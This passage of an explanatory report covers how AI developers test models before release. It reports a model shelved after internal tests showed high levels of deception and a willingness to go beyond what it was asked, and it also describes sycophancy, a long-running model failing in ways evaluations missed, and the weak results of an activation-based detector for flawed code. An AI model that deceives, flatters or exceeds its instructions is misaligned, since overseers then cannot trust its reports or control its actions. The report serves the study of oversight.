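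Wen and colleagues then tried a detector based on the model's internal activations. A similar detector had been almost perfect at finding flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. A detector that works on deliberately planted faults may therefore be useless as a release check for faults that arise during ordinary training.

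### A release gate that held

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

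Those statements describe the model's behaviour but not what in its training caused it, so they don't link the case to over-optimisation. The decision is still a useful contrast with GPT-4o. In May 2025, OpenAI said that it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, but deception helped to block a launch in 2026.

The kinds of test had also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of that model's predecessor for deception and obedience to restrictions, along with evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Outside evaluators are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. The card also lists deployment simulation, in which the developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's replies, has the candidate model write new ones and checks those for new kinds of failure (The Daily Pac, *OpenAI’s Deployment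 Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding*, 2026).

The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but the sycophancy of April 2025 was common enough for users to notice within days. A simulation on ordinary conversations would probably have exposed it if the grader penalised flattery. A grader trained on thumbs-up data might have given the sycophantic replies high scores.

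Even a broad set of tests can miss unfamiliar failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This process selects checkpoints in stages and exposes few people to a mistake at each stage.

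A company can also overrule its own release checks, as OpenAI did with its expert testers in 2025. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision on GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be making it.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed an earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. This requirement would work as a stopping rule, because a run without adequate evidence of safety would have to end before the model was finished.
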